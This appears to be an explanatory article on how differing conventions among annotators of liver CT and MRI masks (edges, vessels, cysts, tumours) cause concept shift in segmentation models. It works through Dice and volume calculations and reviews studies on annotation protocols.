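# Annotation variability and style drift in medical reference labels as a source of concept shift

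## What a medical reference label is and how its meaning can shift

A reference label is an expert's annotation of a medical image. Developers use these labels to train machine-learning models and score their output. In radiology, the label may be a diagnosis, a severity grade or the outline of an organ. Papers often call it the "ground truth", although it records a human judgement. Experts' judgements differ, which researchers call annotation variability. One expert or team can also gradually start drawing outlines wider or narrower over months or years, which is style drift. Either can give the same image a different label even when the patients and scanners stay the same. Such a change is a form of concept shift, which is a change between training and use in $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of a label $Y$ given an image $X$. A model trained before the change keeps applying the old relation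 between images and labels.

### From the scan to the clinic

An abdominal CT scan is a stack of slices made of voxels (3D pixels), each storing a number for how strongly the tissue at that spot absorbs X-rays. To label the liver, an annotator goes through the slices and marks every voxel as liver or not liver, which produces a segmentation mask. A neural network trained on many pairs of scans and masks can then produce masks for new scans. The liver's volume is the number of liver voxels multiplied by the volume of one voxel. *Large Scale MRI Collection and Segmentation of Cirrhotic Liver* (2024), which presents a dataset of MRI scans of scarred livers, lists surgical planning, transplant assessment and disease monitoring as uses for that volume. Newer systems pass the mask directly to later steps, as in *An Agentic AI Workflow for Liver Lesion Segmentation and Structured Radiology Reporting*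 (2026), where the software goes from segmentation to a written radiology report.

Annotators now often correct a program's draft instead of drawing masks from scratch. For the scarred-liver dataset, four clinicians corrected a program's drafts, which cut the time per scan from about 30 minutes to 10. *LiMT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer version of this procedure for 150 CT cases from one Chinese hospital. The team trained a model on LiTS, a public benchmark of liver and tumour scans, and used it to draft the masks. Five radiologists corrected the drafts, the team took a majority vote, and the radiologists reviewed the ambiguous regions together. This produces a consensus label, one label made from several people's work. The label depends on a label standard, meaning all the written and unwritten rules that decide which label an image gets, such as whether a vessel at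 the liver's edge counts as liver or which lesions deserve a mask.

### Measuring the distance between two masks

Most studies compare masks by the Dice score. With $A$ for the predicted mask and $B$ for the reference mask, *Opportunistic Promptable Segmentation* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where the bars count voxels and $A \cap B$ is the region that both masks mark. Identical masks score 1 and masks without any overlap score 0. Relative volume difference (RVD), which the LiTS scoring system also uses according to *Context-aware PolyUNet for Liver and Lesion Segmentation from Abdominal CT Images* (2021), ignores position and compares sizes. In its signed form it is

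$$\text{RVD} = 100 \cdot \frac{|A| - |B|}{|B|}$$

so that +5 means a mask 5% too large.

The same 1 mm contour error changes Dice and RVD much more for a small lesion than for the liver. If the liver were a sphere of 71 mm radius, or about 1,500 ml, a mask that runs 1 mm outside the surface everywhere would score a Dice of 0.979 and an RVD of +4.3%, which is 64 ml of non-liver tissue. For a spherical lesion of 5 mm radius, the same extra millimetre lowers Dice to 0.73 and increases the volume by 73%. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns of this sensitivity in small structures. Dice also penalises the opposite error more, since drawing the lesion 1 mm too small gives 0.68, compared with 0.73 for drawing it 1 mm too large. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes this as a preference for oversegmentation, so tuning a model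 by Dice slightly favours wide contours.

### Random error and systematic bias

Inter-annotator variability is the difference between several people's labels of the same image, and intra-annotator variability is the difference between one person's repeated labels of it. In the LiMT project, agreement among the five radiologists rose from a Dice of 96.15% to 98.32% for the liver and from 88.46% to 94.78% for lesions after a vote and joint review. All five corrected the same machine draft, so they probably agreed more than they would have if they had labeled the images from scratch.

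Variability of either kind can hold two quite different things. Write the volume that annotator $i$ marks as

$$V_i = V + b + e_i$$

with $V$ the volume the label should have, $b$ an offset that recurs in every label, and $e_i$ an error that falls now one way and now the other. The part $e_i$ is random error: a hand that slips, a slice read in a hurry. Averaging $n$ independent labels shrinks its typical size by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The offset $b$ is systematic bias, for instance a habit of drawing outside the visible edge, and averaging does nothing to it as long as the annotators share it. With a random error of 40 ml and a bias of 64 ml, sixteen labels bring the random part of the average down to 10 ml and leave the 64 ml where it was.

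Dice cannot distinguish a consistent boundary offset from one that changes direction. For the ball-shaped liver described earlier, a mask that runs 1 mm outside the entire surface and a mask that runs 1 mm outside half the surface and 1 mm inside the other half both score 0.979. The RVD is +4.3% for the first mask and practically zero for the second. A stable systematic difference, like that of the first mask, is an annotation style, whether it belongs to a person, a team or a whole dataset. Annotation styles can change the meaning of a label far more than random slips can.

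### Why the image causes the mask

What a model learns from a reference label depends on whether the image causes the label. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) suggests checking this by asking whether digitally editing the image before anyone labels it could change the label. It could change a segmentation mask, because annotators draw the mask by looking at the image. But editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, because the pathologist examines the tissue, and the disease causes both the result and the lesion's appearance. Predicting an effect from its cause is a causal task, and predicting a cause from its effect is an anticausal one, a distinction that Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues examined in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). The same disease can involve both kinds of label, since predicting whether a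 dermatologist will label the lesion "suspicious" by eye is a causal task.

For the liver, the chain is $Z \to X \to Y$: the patient's real anatomy $Z$ affects the scan $X$, and it affects the mask $Y$ only through the scan. Training uses only $X$ and $Y$ and rewards agreement with $Y$, so the best model it can produce is one that reproduces $P(Y \mid X)$, the distribution of masks these annotators would draw on a given scan. Castro and colleagues conclude that a model trained on such labels "will attempt to replicate the (most often manual) annotation process" and does not predict the true anatomy.

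Skilled annotators follow the anatomy closely over most of the liver's surface, so a model that imitates them does too. But where their habits depart from the anatomy, the model learns the habits. If they always draw 1 mm wide, a model that imitates them perfectly also draws 1 mm wide. The causal chain can also be more complicated. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator who knows a tumour's grade may draw its border differently, which adds an arrow from the diagnosis to the mask. The mask is still a consequence of the image, so the task stays causal. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *No Fair Lunch*. Their general diagram has the underlying condition cause the label directly, and they add that segmentation "may be better modelled" as the chain above.

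### Five ways for the data to shift

Dataset shift is any mismatch between the data a model trains on and the data it meets in use. Castro and colleagues sort it by asking which link of the causal chain has changed. When the image causes the label, the joint probability of anatomy, image and label splits into

$$P(Z)\,P(X \mid Z)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

and when the label is a cause, as with a biopsy-proven disease, into

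$$P(Y)\,P(Z \mid Y)\,P(X \mid Z).$$

The factor $P(X \mid Z)$, which describes how the image depends on the anatomy, appears in both, so there are five distinct factors. A change in each one is a named type of shift.

| Shift | What changes | Where it applies | An example from the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | $P(Z)$ | image causes label | The new hospital sees more patients with shrunken, scarred livers |
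| Annotation | $P(Y \mid X)$ | image causes label | The new hospital's annotators leave out vessels that the old ones included |
| Prevalence | $P(Y)$ | label causes image | More of the scanned patients have biopsy-proven cancer |
| Manifestation | $P(Z \mid Y)$ | label causes image | Patients arrive earlier, so the same cancer shows as smaller tumours |
| Acquisition | $P(X \mid Z)$ | both | The scanner takes 5 mm slices in place of 1 mm slices |

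Only population, acquisition and annotation shift apply to a mask drawn by eye. Population shift is the mildest of these. Castro and colleagues argue that a predictor trained in one place remains valid in another if the training data cover the kinds of patient it will be used on.

The LiMT project ran into two of the other shifts at once. Its drafting model was trained on LiTS, which consists mostly of thin slices. On the new hospital's scans, the draft livers matched the clinicians' masks at a Dice of 90.61% for 1.25 mm slices but 79.14% for 5 mm slices. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the scarcity of thick slices in LiTS, which is an acquisition shift. For tumours, agreement was below 10%, which they attribute to the make-up of LiTS and to its labels. LiTS covers only malignant disease and puts every tumour under one uniform mask, whereas LiMT has a separate mask for each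 of four kinds of lesion, two of them benign. LiTS had no category for a cyst, which LiMT marks as a lesion, so better scans would not have taught the drafting model to mark one. Some of the gap surely also comes from the difficulty of finding tumours at all, since even a network trained on LiMT's own labels reached only 58.80%.

### Two definitions of annotation shift

Castro and colleagues define annotation shift as a difference in $P(Y \mid X)$ between training and use, so annotators in the two settings would tend to label the same image differently. Their examples are health centres that use slightly different annotation policies or grading scales, and images labelled by trainees in one place and senior radiologists in the other.

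Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, a master's thesis from TU Delft, objects that this makes annotation shift hard to distinguish from concept shift in general. The thesis splits $Y$ into $Y_{\text{true}}$, the underlying state, such as how severe a disease really is, and $Y_{\text{label}}$, what the annotator wrote down. Annotation shift is then a change in $P(Y_{\text{label}} \mid Y_{\text{true}})$. The idea that a label imperfectly reflects something hidden is common in this literature. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call training labels a "potentially noisy reflection" of an unobserved condition. For masks, *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation* (2026) gives each hospital its own probability of marking a voxel that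 truly belongs to the lesion and its own probability of leaving out a voxel that doesn't. This approximation is workable but crude for style, because it gives every background voxel in a scan the same chance of a false mark, while an annotator who draws wide outlines errs only along the edge.

The reason for separating the two becomes clear if one supposes that the label depends on the image only through the true state. Then

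$$P(Y_{\text{label}} \mid X) = \sum_{y} P(Y_{\text{label}} \mid Y_{\text{true}} = y)\; P(Y_{\text{true}} = y \mid X).$$

The left side is Castro's quantity, and the first factor on the right is Ianatchkova's. The remaining factor depends on how a given disease looks on the scanner and how common it is. Replacing the scanner can therefore change the left side even if nobody has changed a labelling rule.

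Ianatchkova's own example is a radiologist who adapts to another hospital's scanner. Suppose a liver lesion is 10 mm wide. Scanner A shows it as a dark patch 10 mm wide, while scanner B blurs it into a 12 mm patch that looks exactly like a real 12 mm lesion on scanner A. A radiologist who knows about the blur draws 10 mm for the patch from scanner B and 12 mm for the identical patch from scanner A. The same image then has two labels, so $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed. This is annotation shift by Castro's formula but not by Ianatchkova's, because a 10 mm lesion gets a 10 mm mask on either scanner and only the acquisition has changed.

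The two formulas can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a colleague traces whatever is dark, on any scanner, identical images get identical masks, so there is no annotation shift under Castro's formula. Yet the 10 mm lesion gets a 10 mm mask on scanner A and a 12 mm mask on scanner B, so $P(Y_{\text{label}} \mid Y_{\text{true}})$ changes even though the colleague's habits do not. Neither formula alone isolates human behaviour. Ianatchkova therefore requires grounds to believe that the same true state produces comparable images in both places before a change in $P(Y_{\text{label}} \mid X)$ is read as annotation shift. This condition rules out the example, because the lesion would look the same on both scanners.

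For most purposes, it makes sense to combine the two meanings and define annotation shift as concept shift caused by a change in how people label, with patients and scanners held fixed. Anyone with images and labels can estimate Castro's quantity, but $Y_{\text{true}}$ is usually unobserved, which is why Ianatchkova tests indirect signs of annotation shift on synthetic data and hip X-rays. In a liver mask, even the true label can be unclear, because a boundary voxel may be half liver and half fat, and a yes-or-no mask needs a convention for such voxels.

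### Why matching the images is not enough

Much of the work on making models transfer between hospitals aims to make the images, or the features a network extracts from them, similar across sites. Some methods normalise brightness and contrast. Others train the network until a second network can no longer predict which hospital a scan came from, or give more weight to training scans that resemble the new hospital's. All of these methods adjust for differences in $P(X)$, and they help when $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same at both sites.

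Two hospitals could label the same scans differently, with annotators at the first drawing 1 mm outside the liver's surface and annotators at the second 1 mm inside. The image distributions would be identical, so aligning them would change nothing. On the ball-shaped liver from before, a model that reproduces the first hospital's masks exactly would still score a Dice of only 0.958 at the second and overstate the volume by 8.8%, about 127 ml. More unlabelled scans from the second hospital would not help either, because the scans would be the same wherever its annotators drew the boundary. Castro and colleagues argue more generally that, in a causal task, the distribution of images carries no information about the labelling rule.

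In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey of more than 82 studies, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) also conclude that neither standard transfer learning nor conventional domain adaptation can guarantee that a model generalises under concept shift. Tools for diagnosing shifts can also fail to account for it. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) built a method that sorts shifts into changes of prevalence, changes in the images, and mixtures of both. Their definitions assume that $P(Y \mid X)$ is preserved, so the method has no category for a changed label standard. They also warn that the wrong remedy can severely harm a model, which is a reason to check whether the labels have changed before harmonising anything.

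In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much shifts in annotation matter in real data, using multiple sclerosis brain lesions from 53 patients at four centres, labelled by seven annotators. When they trained a model on one annotator's masks and tested it on another's, they attributed a change of 7.4% in Dice to annotation and 1.6% to image acquisition. When they trained on some centres and tested on another, they attributed 6.5% to acquisition and 2.6% to annotation. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the spreads are wider than the averages (±8.9 around the 7.4) and the method needs labelled data from both the training and test settings. The larger share moved from annotation to acquisition between the two experiments, as the causal account predicts, and better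 image matching could address only the acquisition share.

In the remaining cases, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution unless we know how the labelling changed. If annotators at the second hospital are known to draw outlines exactly 2 mm inside those drawn at the first, a program can trim every mask by 2 mm. Otherwise, someone has to calibrate the labels or redo some of them, which Castro and colleagues call tedious and time-consuming.

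## Where the liver's boundary is undecided: blurred edges, vessels and cysts

Trimming every mask by a fixed 2 mm only corrects for annotators who differ by a fixed 2 mm, but real disagreements about the liver vary from place to place. Most of the organ is clearly liver. The doubtful voxels lie along the outer edge (where one voxel can contain both liver and fat), around the large veins that enter and leave the organ, and in cysts and tumours. In these places the scan is compatible with more than one mask, so the annotator has to follow a convention, written or not.

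### Blurred edges

CT scanners express density in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. A voxel that holds two tissues shows their average, which is the partial-volume effect. If a fraction $f$ of the voxel is liver and the rest is fat, its value is

$$H = f\,H_{\text{liver}} + (1-f)\,H_{\text{fat}}.$$

Suppose the liver measures 110 HU after contrast injection and the surrounding fat measures −100 HU. A voxel that is half liver and half fat then has a value of 5 HU. Drawing the edge at 5 HU is a sensible convention because the fat inside the mask and the liver left outside it roughly cancel, so the volume is right on average.

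But annotators look at shades of grey, not at numbers. A screen can't usefully show the whole range of densities at once, so the viewing software spreads its greys over a chosen window of values and shows everything below the window as black and everything above it as white. Someone who centres the window on 60 HU sees a 60 HU voxel as mid-grey, and such a voxel has a liver fraction of

$$f = \frac{60 - (-100)}{110 - (-100)} \approx 0.76.$$

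If this annotator draws the boundary at mid-grey, a voxel must be at least 76% liver to be included in the mask, whereas a colleague who draws it at 5 HU includes voxels that are only 50% liver. Both have carefully traced a visible edge, but the colleague's mask is larger all the way round.

The size difference depends on the angle at which the liver's surface crosses the slice. If the surface is at right angles to the slice plane, the edge is sharp and the two contours nearly coincide. If it lies 30 degrees from the slice plane, it crosses a 5 mm slice over a sideways distance of $5/\tan 30° = 8.7$ mm, and the liver fraction rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that distance. The step from 50% to 76% covers 26% of the distance, or 2.3 mm, which is about three voxels on a typical abdominal CT. Measured perpendicular to the liver's surface, the gap is 1.1 mm.

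The gap is proportional to slice thickness, so on 1 mm slices the same two people would draw contours less than half a millimetre apart. Slice thickness varies a lot even within one dataset, so one fixed drawing habit produces different offsets on different scans. *The Liver Tumor Segmentation Benchmark (LiTS)* (Bilic, Christ and colleagues, 2023) reports slices from 0.45 to 6 mm thick in scans from seven sites. For a spherical 1,500 ml liver surrounded by fat, the mask at the 60 HU setting is smaller than at 5 HU by about 41 ml, averaged over every angle, if the slices are 5 mm thick, and by about 8 ml if they are 1 mm thick.

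No single display setting puts mid-grey at the halfway point between liver and fat and also between liver and gallbladder. Bile has a density close to that of water. If it measures 10 HU, a voxel that is half liver and half gallbladder measures 60 HU, so the setting that cuts the liver short against fat puts the edge exactly halfway against the gallbladder. Centring the window on 5 HU would correct the edge against fat, but the gallbladder would then look as light as something inside the liver's edge.

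Some teams report the window setting they used. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Validation and Optimization of Multi-Organ Segmentation on Clinical Imaging Archives*, labelled livers at a "window and level of 35 and 190" HU. They probably mean a centre of 35 HU and a width of 190 HU, because the reverse would show the liver as black. With the centre at 35 HU, a voxel on the border between liver and fat appears mid-grey when it is 64% liver.

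Where the liver touches something of similar density, the grey level hardly helps to locate the boundary. The CHAOS challenge's *Data Information and Details*, from a 2019 contest in segmenting abdominal organs, lists such neighbours among the difficulties of its CT scans. In one of its examples the boundary between the liver and the heart is almost invisible, and in another partial-volume blurring hides the boundary with the right kidney. Rearranging the mixing formula gives the liver fraction as $f = (H - H_n)/(H_{\text{liver}} - H_n)$, where $H_n$ is the neighbour's density, so noise in $H$ is divided by the contrast between the two tissues. Noise of 15 HU changes the estimated fraction by 7 percentage points against fat, but by 30 points against muscle at 60 HU. When contrast is this low, annotators have to rely on the organ's shape in nearby slices and on what they expect a liver to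 look like.

MRI has no fixed density scale, and the liver's blurred edge can look different between images. One of the CHAOS sequences records the signal twice, once when the signals from water and fat add up and once when they oppose each other. In the second image, a voxel with equal signals from water and fat goes black, which gives the liver a thin black outline. Kavur, Gezer and colleagues (2020), in *CHAOS challenge*, give both images the same reference mask because the two recordings line up, although the edge voxels are grey in one and black in the other. Whether the black line belongs to the liver is again a matter of convention. The MRI slices in CHAOS are 4.4 to 8 mm thick, and a liver surface at 30 degrees to the slice plane shifts 14 mm sideways as it crosses an 8 mm slice.

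### What a millimetre costs

A small offset $d$ over the whole surface changes a mask's volume by roughly the surface area times $d$, and its Dice score falls by about half of the relative change in volume:

$$\Delta V \approx S\,d, \qquad \text{Dice} \approx 1 - \frac{S\,d}{2V}.$$

The 1,500 ml ball has a surface of 634 cm², so for a contour 1 mm too wide the formulas give an extra volume of 63 ml and a Dice score of 0.979. These are almost exactly the figures worked out earlier. Most readers would interpret that score as near-perfect agreement.

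The volume in this example is realistic. *Comparison of Manual, Semi-Automatic, and Automatic CT-Based Methods for Liver Volume Segmentation* (Dogan, Simsek and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 1,504 ml from manual outlines of the livers of 86 people without known disease. However, the example understates the effect of an offset, because a ball has the smallest surface of any shape with the same volume. Every real liver therefore gains or loses more volume per millimetre. If a liver had one and a half times the ball's surface, a 1 mm offset would add 95 ml, or 6.3%, and Dice would still be 0.97. The effect is probably larger still in livers with cirrhosis, because scarring makes their surface knobbly.

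Dogan and colleagues also show that Dice can favour the more biased method. They compared their manual masks with those of several programs, among them TotalSegmentator, a public model that segments about a hundred structures on CT. Its liver masks were on average 14 ml larger than the manual ones, with a Dice score of 0.938. Another deep-learning program scored higher, at 0.946, although its masks were 46 ml too large, which the team attributes to a tendency to draw the boundary too far out. On the ball, 46 ml corresponds to an offset of 0.7 mm. That offset accounts for the volume error but would alone leave Dice at about 0.985, so most of the mismatch with the manual masks must come from other errors, many of which cancel in the total volume.

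### Vessels

The inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body to the heart, runs in a groove along the back of the liver. The hepatic veins carry blood from the liver into it. The portal vein brings blood from the gut, enters through the hilum, a cleft on the underside of the liver, and branches through the whole organ. The gallbladder sits in a hollow nearby. An annotator has to decide where the vena cava stops and the liver starts, how deep to cut into the hilum, and whether a vein surrounded by liver tissue counts as liver.

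The answers vary partly because people want masks for different purposes. Tang and colleagues were repairing a model that had failed on 51 scans, many showing scarred livers, and wanted the mask to cover one continuous organ. Jeltsch, Monnin and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Liver Segmentation Protocol Enables More Consistent and Robust Annotations*, had radiomics in mind. Radiomics computes statistics of brightness and texture inside a mask, so a stray vein or patch of fat can distort the result. Raab, Strotzer and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic segmentation of liver structures in multi-phase MRI*, wanted to help assess how well each part of the liver works, which requires masks of liver tissue alone. *Post-TIPS Prediction via Multimodal Interaction* (2025) presents scans of patients who received a shunt, a tube that connects the portal vein to a hepatic vein to relieve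 pressure, and in these scans the vessels themselves are of interest.

Other datasets exist mainly for comparing software. Besides LiTS and CHAOS, these include SLIVER07, from a 2007 contest, and BTCV, from a 2015 contest on abdominal organs. The data catalogue DataMed reproduces BTCV's list of labels. The clearest statement of SLIVER07's rule is second-hand, in *README_0018_sliver07*, which accompanies the CADS-dataset, a later collection of scans. The table compares the rules.

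| Source | Vessels inside the liver | Vena cava, hilum, gallbladder | Cysts and tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, CT | Included if within the liver's main contour; shunts included | Gallbladder separate; no rule for the vena cava | Fluid inside the liver excluded; no rule for tumours |
| Jeltsch and colleagues, MRI | Small vessels included | All excluded, also the ligaments | No rule |
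| Raab and colleagues, MRI | Excluded, with labels of their own | Vessels excluded | Excluded, with one shared label |
| *Post-TIPS Prediction via Multimodal Interaction*, CT | Portal branches have their own label | Vena cava and central portal vein have their own labels | No rule |
| SLIVER07, according to CADS-dataset | Included | No rule | No rule, though some scans contain them |
| BTCV, according to DataMed | Portal vein has its own label | Vena cava and gallbladder have their own labels | No rule |
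| LiTS, Bilic and colleagues | No rule | No rule | Tumours have their own label; no rule for cysts |
| CHAOS, CHAOS challenge's *Evaluation* | No rule | No rule | Healthy livers only |

Tang and colleagues label a branch of the portal vein deep in the right half of the liver as liver, while Raab and colleagues exclude it, which leaves a hole in the labeled liver. Neither choice is a mistake. Tang and colleagues even count a shunt, an artificial tube, as liver so that the organ stays in one piece.

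The empty cells in the LiTS row matter most because so many models are trained on LiTS, including the one that drafted the masks for LiMT. Bilic and colleagues describe who made the labels. A radiologist with more than three years' experience in cancer imaging marked each slice as "Tumor", "Healthy Liver" or neither, three further readers checked the result, and the most senior of them settled conflicts. Their annotation protocol doesn't specify how to treat the vena cava or the hilum. The CHAOS organisers likewise describe their annotators and the discussions between them. They identify very low contrast between the liver and the vena cava as a hard case but don't write down how to resolve it. Readers have to infer the rule from the masks. The SLIVER07 entry also deserves some caution, because the same description lists the body region of these liver scans as the chest.

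The partial-volume effect complicates even the simple rule of excluding every vessel. Suppose a contrast-filled vein measures 170 HU and the liver tissue around it 110 HU. If the vein is 2 mm thick and lies flat within a 5 mm slice, it fills at most 40% of any voxel, so the voxel measures at most 134 HU. Noise can make that hard to distinguish from the surrounding tissue. On 1 mm slices the same vein would show its full 170 HU. An annotator who cuts out all visible vessels will therefore cut out more of them on thinner slices. Visibility also depends on the timing of the contrast agent. Kavur and colleagues note that in the portal venous phase, when most liver scans are taken, the portal veins stand out well and the hepatic veins only to some extent.

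*Automated segmentation of liver and hepatic vessels* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how poor vessel labels can be in practice. Three radiologists helped make careful reference masks under expert supervision, and the same three outlined 44 scans with the software they use in routine clinical work. The routine outlines matched the reference at a Dice of 0.97 for the whole liver, 0.74 for the vena cava, 0.58 for the portal veins and 0.52 for the hepatic veins. Some of this gap comes from the different software and the quicker routine work, and small errors lower Dice more on thin structures. Even so, a liver mask with every vessel removed inherits some of that inconsistency along every vein. Jeltsch and colleagues chose the compromise in the table because it would be "too tedious to segment all the small vessels".

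Weighing a piece of liver after surgery might show which rule is right. *Accuracy of Estimation of Graft Size for Living-Related Liver Transplantation* (Mokry, Bellemann and colleagues, 2014) reports such measurements for 16 healthy people who each donated part of their liver. Before the operations, two observers each measured the future graft twice on CT. One program gave the volume with and without vessels, while a second, manual program always included them. After surgeons removed the grafts, the team flushed out the blood with salt water and weighed each graft on a precision balance.

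| Measurement | Mean | Mean error against weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at surgery | 636.1 g | |
| Manual program, with vessels | 642.9 ml | −1.5% (±14.2) |
| Semi-automatic program, with vessels | 623.8 ml | −2.7% (±13.0) |
| Semi-automatic program, without vessels | 605.2 ml | −6.5% (±14.1) |

Including the vessels gave volumes closer to the weight and changed the mean by 19 ml, or 3%. That is more than the average difference between the two observers, which was about 5 ml with or without vessels, but less than the average difference between one observer's first and second readings, which reached 37 ml with vessels included. Errors for single donors ranged from roughly −27% to +21%, so 16 donors can't establish much about a 3% effect. Part of that scatter probably comes from surgeons not cutting exactly where the observers had placed the border on the scan.

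The comparison also takes 1 g to equal 1 ml, but liver tissue is slightly denser than water. At 1.05 g/ml, a commonly used value, grafts of 636 g would occupy 606 ml, almost exactly the volume without vessels. This would make physical sense, because the vessels were full of blood during the CT scan but not when the grafts were weighed. So the apparent advantage of including vessels may come from the conversion between grams and millilitres. Even with the weights, someone still has to decide whether the blood inside a liver is part of it. This matters because surgeons use these volumes to judge whether the donor and the recipient will each have enough liver.

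### Cysts and tumours

A liver cyst is a pocket of fluid that adds to the organ's size but not to its function. For most patients, counting cysts as part of the liver changes the measured volume by a few millilitres, but in polycystic disease it can determine the result.

Kline, Ramanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Role of Image Acquisition and Patient Phenotype Variations*, labelled CT scans of people with polycystic kidney disease, many of whom also have liver cysts. On contrast-enhanced scans, the mean liver volume was 2,398 ml, compared with 1,586 ml in a control group, an increase they attribute to the cysts. They describe no rule for cysts, but the masks could only be that large if the annotator included them. Tang and colleagues exclude any fluid within the organ, so under their rule the same livers would measure much smaller. If the whole difference of 812 ml were cyst fluid, a mask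 with the cysts and a perfectly drawn mask without them would have a Dice score of 0.80. The two groups are different people, so this is only a rough estimate. Still, two careful annotators following different rules could differ about as much as a good program and a poor one.

Kline and colleagues also tested TotalSegmentator on 100 such patients. Its liver masks scored a Dice of 0.90, compared with 0.97 for a model trained on similar patients. Unfamiliar anatomy is more likely to be the main cause of this gap than a different rule for cysts, though a difference in rules could add to it. If TotalSegmentator had only left the cysts out, it would have missed much of the liver and marked almost nothing outside it. Instead, it missed 8% of the reference liver, and 10% of what it marked lay outside. Models trained only on the control patients also did badly, at 0.79 and 0.89, although their labels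 came from the same project.

For tumours, the difficulty is often how the word is defined. Bilic and colleagues include "any neoplastic lesion irrespective of origin", meaning any abnormal growth of cells, whether it began in the liver or spread there. A simple cyst is not such a growth, so it isn't "Tumor". It isn't obviously "Healthy Liver" either, and labelling it background, the only other option, would leave a hole in the organ. LiMT avoids this by giving cysts their own label. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) sets out rules for several organs that differ in which tumours they include. Annotators mark "both benign and malignant" tumours in the kidney and all benign and malignant ones in the pancreas, but the liver entry lists only primary tumours and metastases, without saying whether a benign growth counts as a primary tumour. The rules list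 tumour inside the liver's vessels separately, so the part of a cancer that has grown into a vein can get a different label from the rest.

Raab and colleagues began with ten categories, including cysts, several cancers, benign growths and scars from earlier treatment. They merged all ten into a single label, "lesions", because most categories occurred only one to three times in their data and the models kept confusing them. The merged label no longer separates harmless cysts from cancers, so a model trained on it cannot tell them apart.

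The effect of a minimum lesion size can depend on slice thickness. *TriALS* (2026), a benchmark for liver lesions on CT, includes lesions that span at least two consecutive slices, which the paper equates with about 3 mm because its slices are typically 1.25 mm thick. On 5 mm slices, a 4 mm lesion could lie entirely within one slice and be excluded under the same rule. For LiTS, Bilic and colleagues did not annotate scans that contained tiny, uncertain spots. A model trained on such data learns little from it about small, faint lesions, which annotators most need help with.

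Sometimes radiologists disagree about whether there is a lesion at all. For *TriALS*, two radiologists independently labelled 16 scans made without contrast agent, on which many lesions are nearly invisible. Their average Dice score was 0.574, with a standard deviation of 0.490. This is almost the largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, so nearly every scan scored close to 0 or close to 1. In many cases, one radiologist apparently marked something the other did not, or they marked different spots, rather than drawing different edges around the same lesion. Scans made with contrast agent can also be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues note that on LiMT's arterial-phase scans, taken soon after the injection, the bright spots at the border of a haemangioma, a benign tangle of blood vessels, are about as dense as the large vessels in the same slice.

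### What happens when someone writes the rules down

Jeltsch and colleagues tested whether written instructions reduce these disagreements, using MRI scans of 20 patients with chronic liver disease in Lausanne, ten of whom had cirrhosis. A radiologist in training and a radiology technician each outlined every liver on T1-weighted and T2-weighted images, first with minimal instructions and then, at least six weeks later, with a written protocol. This produced 160 segmentations.

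Between the rounds, three experts corrected the first masks together, and the team found that the two annotators differed most at the hilum, the vessels and the ligaments. One annotator had included the hilum and the other had not, and on some scans only one had included the portal vein. One consistently kept a wider margin at the liver's border, which is an annotation style. They also disagreed about where the liver begins and ends. In the first round, at least one annotator had left the topmost or lowest slice of the liver unmarked in 17 of 20 patients on the T2-weighted images and in all 20 on the T1-weighted ones. The liver's top surface lies almost parallel to the slices, so a whole slice can consist of mixed voxels.

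The protocol turns these findings into instructions:

- Adjust the display for each patient until the whole contour is clearly visible, and check the entire contour at a single setting at the end.
- Exclude the hilum, even if this means cutting a niche into the mask.
- Exclude the vena cava and the vessels of the hilum, and leave the small vessels in.
- Exclude two ligaments, the falciform ligament and the ligamentum venosum, because they are not liver tissue.
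- Outline separate parts of the liver separately, so that the software doesn't join them through other tissue.
- Where fluid surrounds the liver, compare several types of image before deciding on the edge.
- Where breathing has blurred the image, draw a few millimetres inside the visible edge.

Agreement between the two annotators improved, as the table shows.

| | Before the protocol | After the protocol |
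|---|---|---|
| Dice, T2-weighted | 0.944 | 0.957 |
| Dice, T1-weighted | 0.953 | 0.957 |
| Patients with an unmarked end slice, T2-weighted | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Patients with an unmarked end slice, T1-weighted | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The improvements in Dice are statistically significant but small, at 0.013 and 0.004, less than the 0.02 drop caused by a uniform 1 mm offset on the ball-shaped liver. Whole-liver Dice was unlikely to change much because the disputed places contain few voxels. A 3 mm slice at the top of the ball, for example, holds only 2 ml. The effect is clearer in single slices. In patients with cirrhosis, the worst tenth of T2-weighted slices scored 0.744 or less before the protocol and 0.867 or less afterwards. In patients without cirrhosis, that threshold rose only from 0.873 to 0.879, so written rules seem to help most where the anatomy is most distorted.

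The annotators did not follow every rule. On some scans, one annotator kept including the portal vein although the protocol excluded it, and more than half of the patients still had an unmarked end slice. The same two people outlined the same 20 livers twice, and no control group repeated the task without instructions, so some of the gain could come from practice, even after a gap of six weeks. The study also measured whether the annotators agreed with each other, and they could have agreed by making the same mistake.

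Two annotators who both follow the rule for blurred images will agree well with each other and both underestimate the liver's volume. Jeltsch and colleagues introduced the rule to avoid including tissue from outside the liver, which is reasonable for radiomics. But if the blurring affected the whole edge of the 1,500 ml ball, a contour 3 mm inside the surface would leave out 182 ml, or 12%. The size of the margin also depends on image quality. If a hospital that uses this protocol buys a faster scanner, on which breathing blurs fewer images, its masks will become larger even though the patients, the annotators and the written rules have stayed the same.

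## How experts differ and what a consensus does with their differences

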